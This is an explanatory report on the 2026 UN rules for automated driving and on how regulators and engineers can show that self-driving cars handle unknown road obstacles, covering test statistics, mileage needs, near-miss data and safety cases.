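In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need audited safety management systems for the whole life of an automated driving system and must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the January draft also lists a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment.

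That draft required the system to detect and respond to objects and events, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It set no single performance threshold, and this general duty does not imply a specific rule such as "detect a 30 cm box at 100 metres". Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

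Experts are still working out which objects count as safety-relevant. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would add children and animals to the examples, because neither can be expected to follow traffic conventions. The list is explicitly incomplete, so other objects can also count. In discussions summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects. Their question shows why a duty to respond to "objects" needs to take account of size or harm.

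Neither set of rules automatically applies everywhere. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice started a six-month objection period for Regulation No. 185 on 28 July 2026, so the regulation wasn't yet in force in early December. Countries that signed the separate agreement behind Regulation No. 26, including the United States, are expected to begin incorporating that regulation into national law, but may decline and give their reasons.

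The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires a manufacturer's safety concept to address the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks.

The United States has no federal performance standard for how automated driving systems detect unknown objects. Existing standards were designed mainly around human-driven vehicles, and NHTSA oversees automated ones through investigations and recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The agency therefore usually acts after a problem has appeared. Several of its current proposals, such as those for vehicles without manual controls, remove or adapt old requirements. In July 2026, it began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. Newsquawk's *US NHTSA says it expects to introduce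 its first federal safety standards* reports that the agency expects binding standards for automated driving by January 2029.

A related standard, FMVSS No. 127, will require automatic emergency braking in most new light vehicles. The 2024 version tests braking for other vehicles and pedestrians, but not for lost cargo. It also tests for false alarms. A car must not brake sharply for a steel plate on the road or when passing between parked cars. The requirement was due to apply from September 2029, but Sidley describes a proposal to delay it by two years and make the tests easier.

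### Can finite tests show safety?

No test programme can include every object that might fall onto a road. The strongest sceptical argument is that, however many objects a car has avoided, the next may differ from all of them in a way that matters.

Engineers can partly answer this objection with statistics. Suppose they record 1,000 obstacles in ordinary driving, and 60 of those are each the only example of their type. Under the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next obstacle is of a new type is about 60/1,000, or 6%. Engineers can therefore use finite data to estimate how often new types will appear, provided that the sample comes from the roads where the car will drive and the types are clearly defined. However, these data can't show what the car will do when it meets a new type of obstacle.

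Experience on the road can address that, but measuring rare harms takes enormous distances. If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate of such crashes is about 3/n per mile. Human drivers in the United States had one police-reported debris crash per 59 million miles, so a fleet would need about 177 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. For deaths, which occurred once per 24 billion miles, it would need 72 billion miles. Both figures assume the same roads and unchanged software, but companies update their software often. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023), Edward Schwalb describes a framework that instead tightens the limit on the remaining risk step by step as evidence accumulates.

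Near misses are more common than crashes and could provide evidence sooner. In October 2026, the European Commission presented UN experts with an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, where 1 is perfect. But this measure works only for things the car has detected. To find near misses with undetected objects, someone would have to check recordings against data from a different sensor, or with a stronger detector that doesn't need to run in real time.

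Redundant sensors make a single sensor's mistake less dangerous only to the extent that they fail on different objects. Limits on where and how fast a car drives are easier to defend. If a car reliably detects small boxes at 48 metres, it can stay below 82 km/h so that it can stop in time, whatever the boxes contain. At that speed it can't keep up with motorway traffic, and the limit has to be lower still on wet roads.

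Another approach is to stop listing kinds of objects. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) does this for rail vehicles. It argues that classifying obstacles by machine learning isn't ready for licensing, so the vehicle should react to the presence of any obstacle, whatever its type. The tests represent every obstacle as a cube with edges between 50 cm and 3 metres, placed at different distances along the track. Engineers can then vary size and distance systematically instead of working through an endless list of objects.

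The idea would transfer only partly to roads. Reflectivity, contrast and shape affect detection too, so tests would have to vary them as well as size. A car that reacted to an object's presence alone would also stop for every large plastic bag. Unlike a train, a car can steer round an obstacle, so it has more choices and can make more mistakes.

A safety case combines such arguments and their supporting evidence in one document. In 2019, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* noted that researchers still had to establish what arguments and evidence would support claims about uncertain perception. The UN rules now require a safety case but do not settle that question. A British paper from September 2026 points out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack specific assessment provisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems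 Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than proof that the technology is safe.

Safety assessment will depend heavily on how precisely manufacturers word their claims. The claim that a car "detects unknown objects" is too vague to test well. If a manufacturer instead claims that the car stops for anything at least 20 cm high, on dry roads and at up to 80 km/h, an assessor can try to disprove this with a dark, flat object the manufacturer has never tested.
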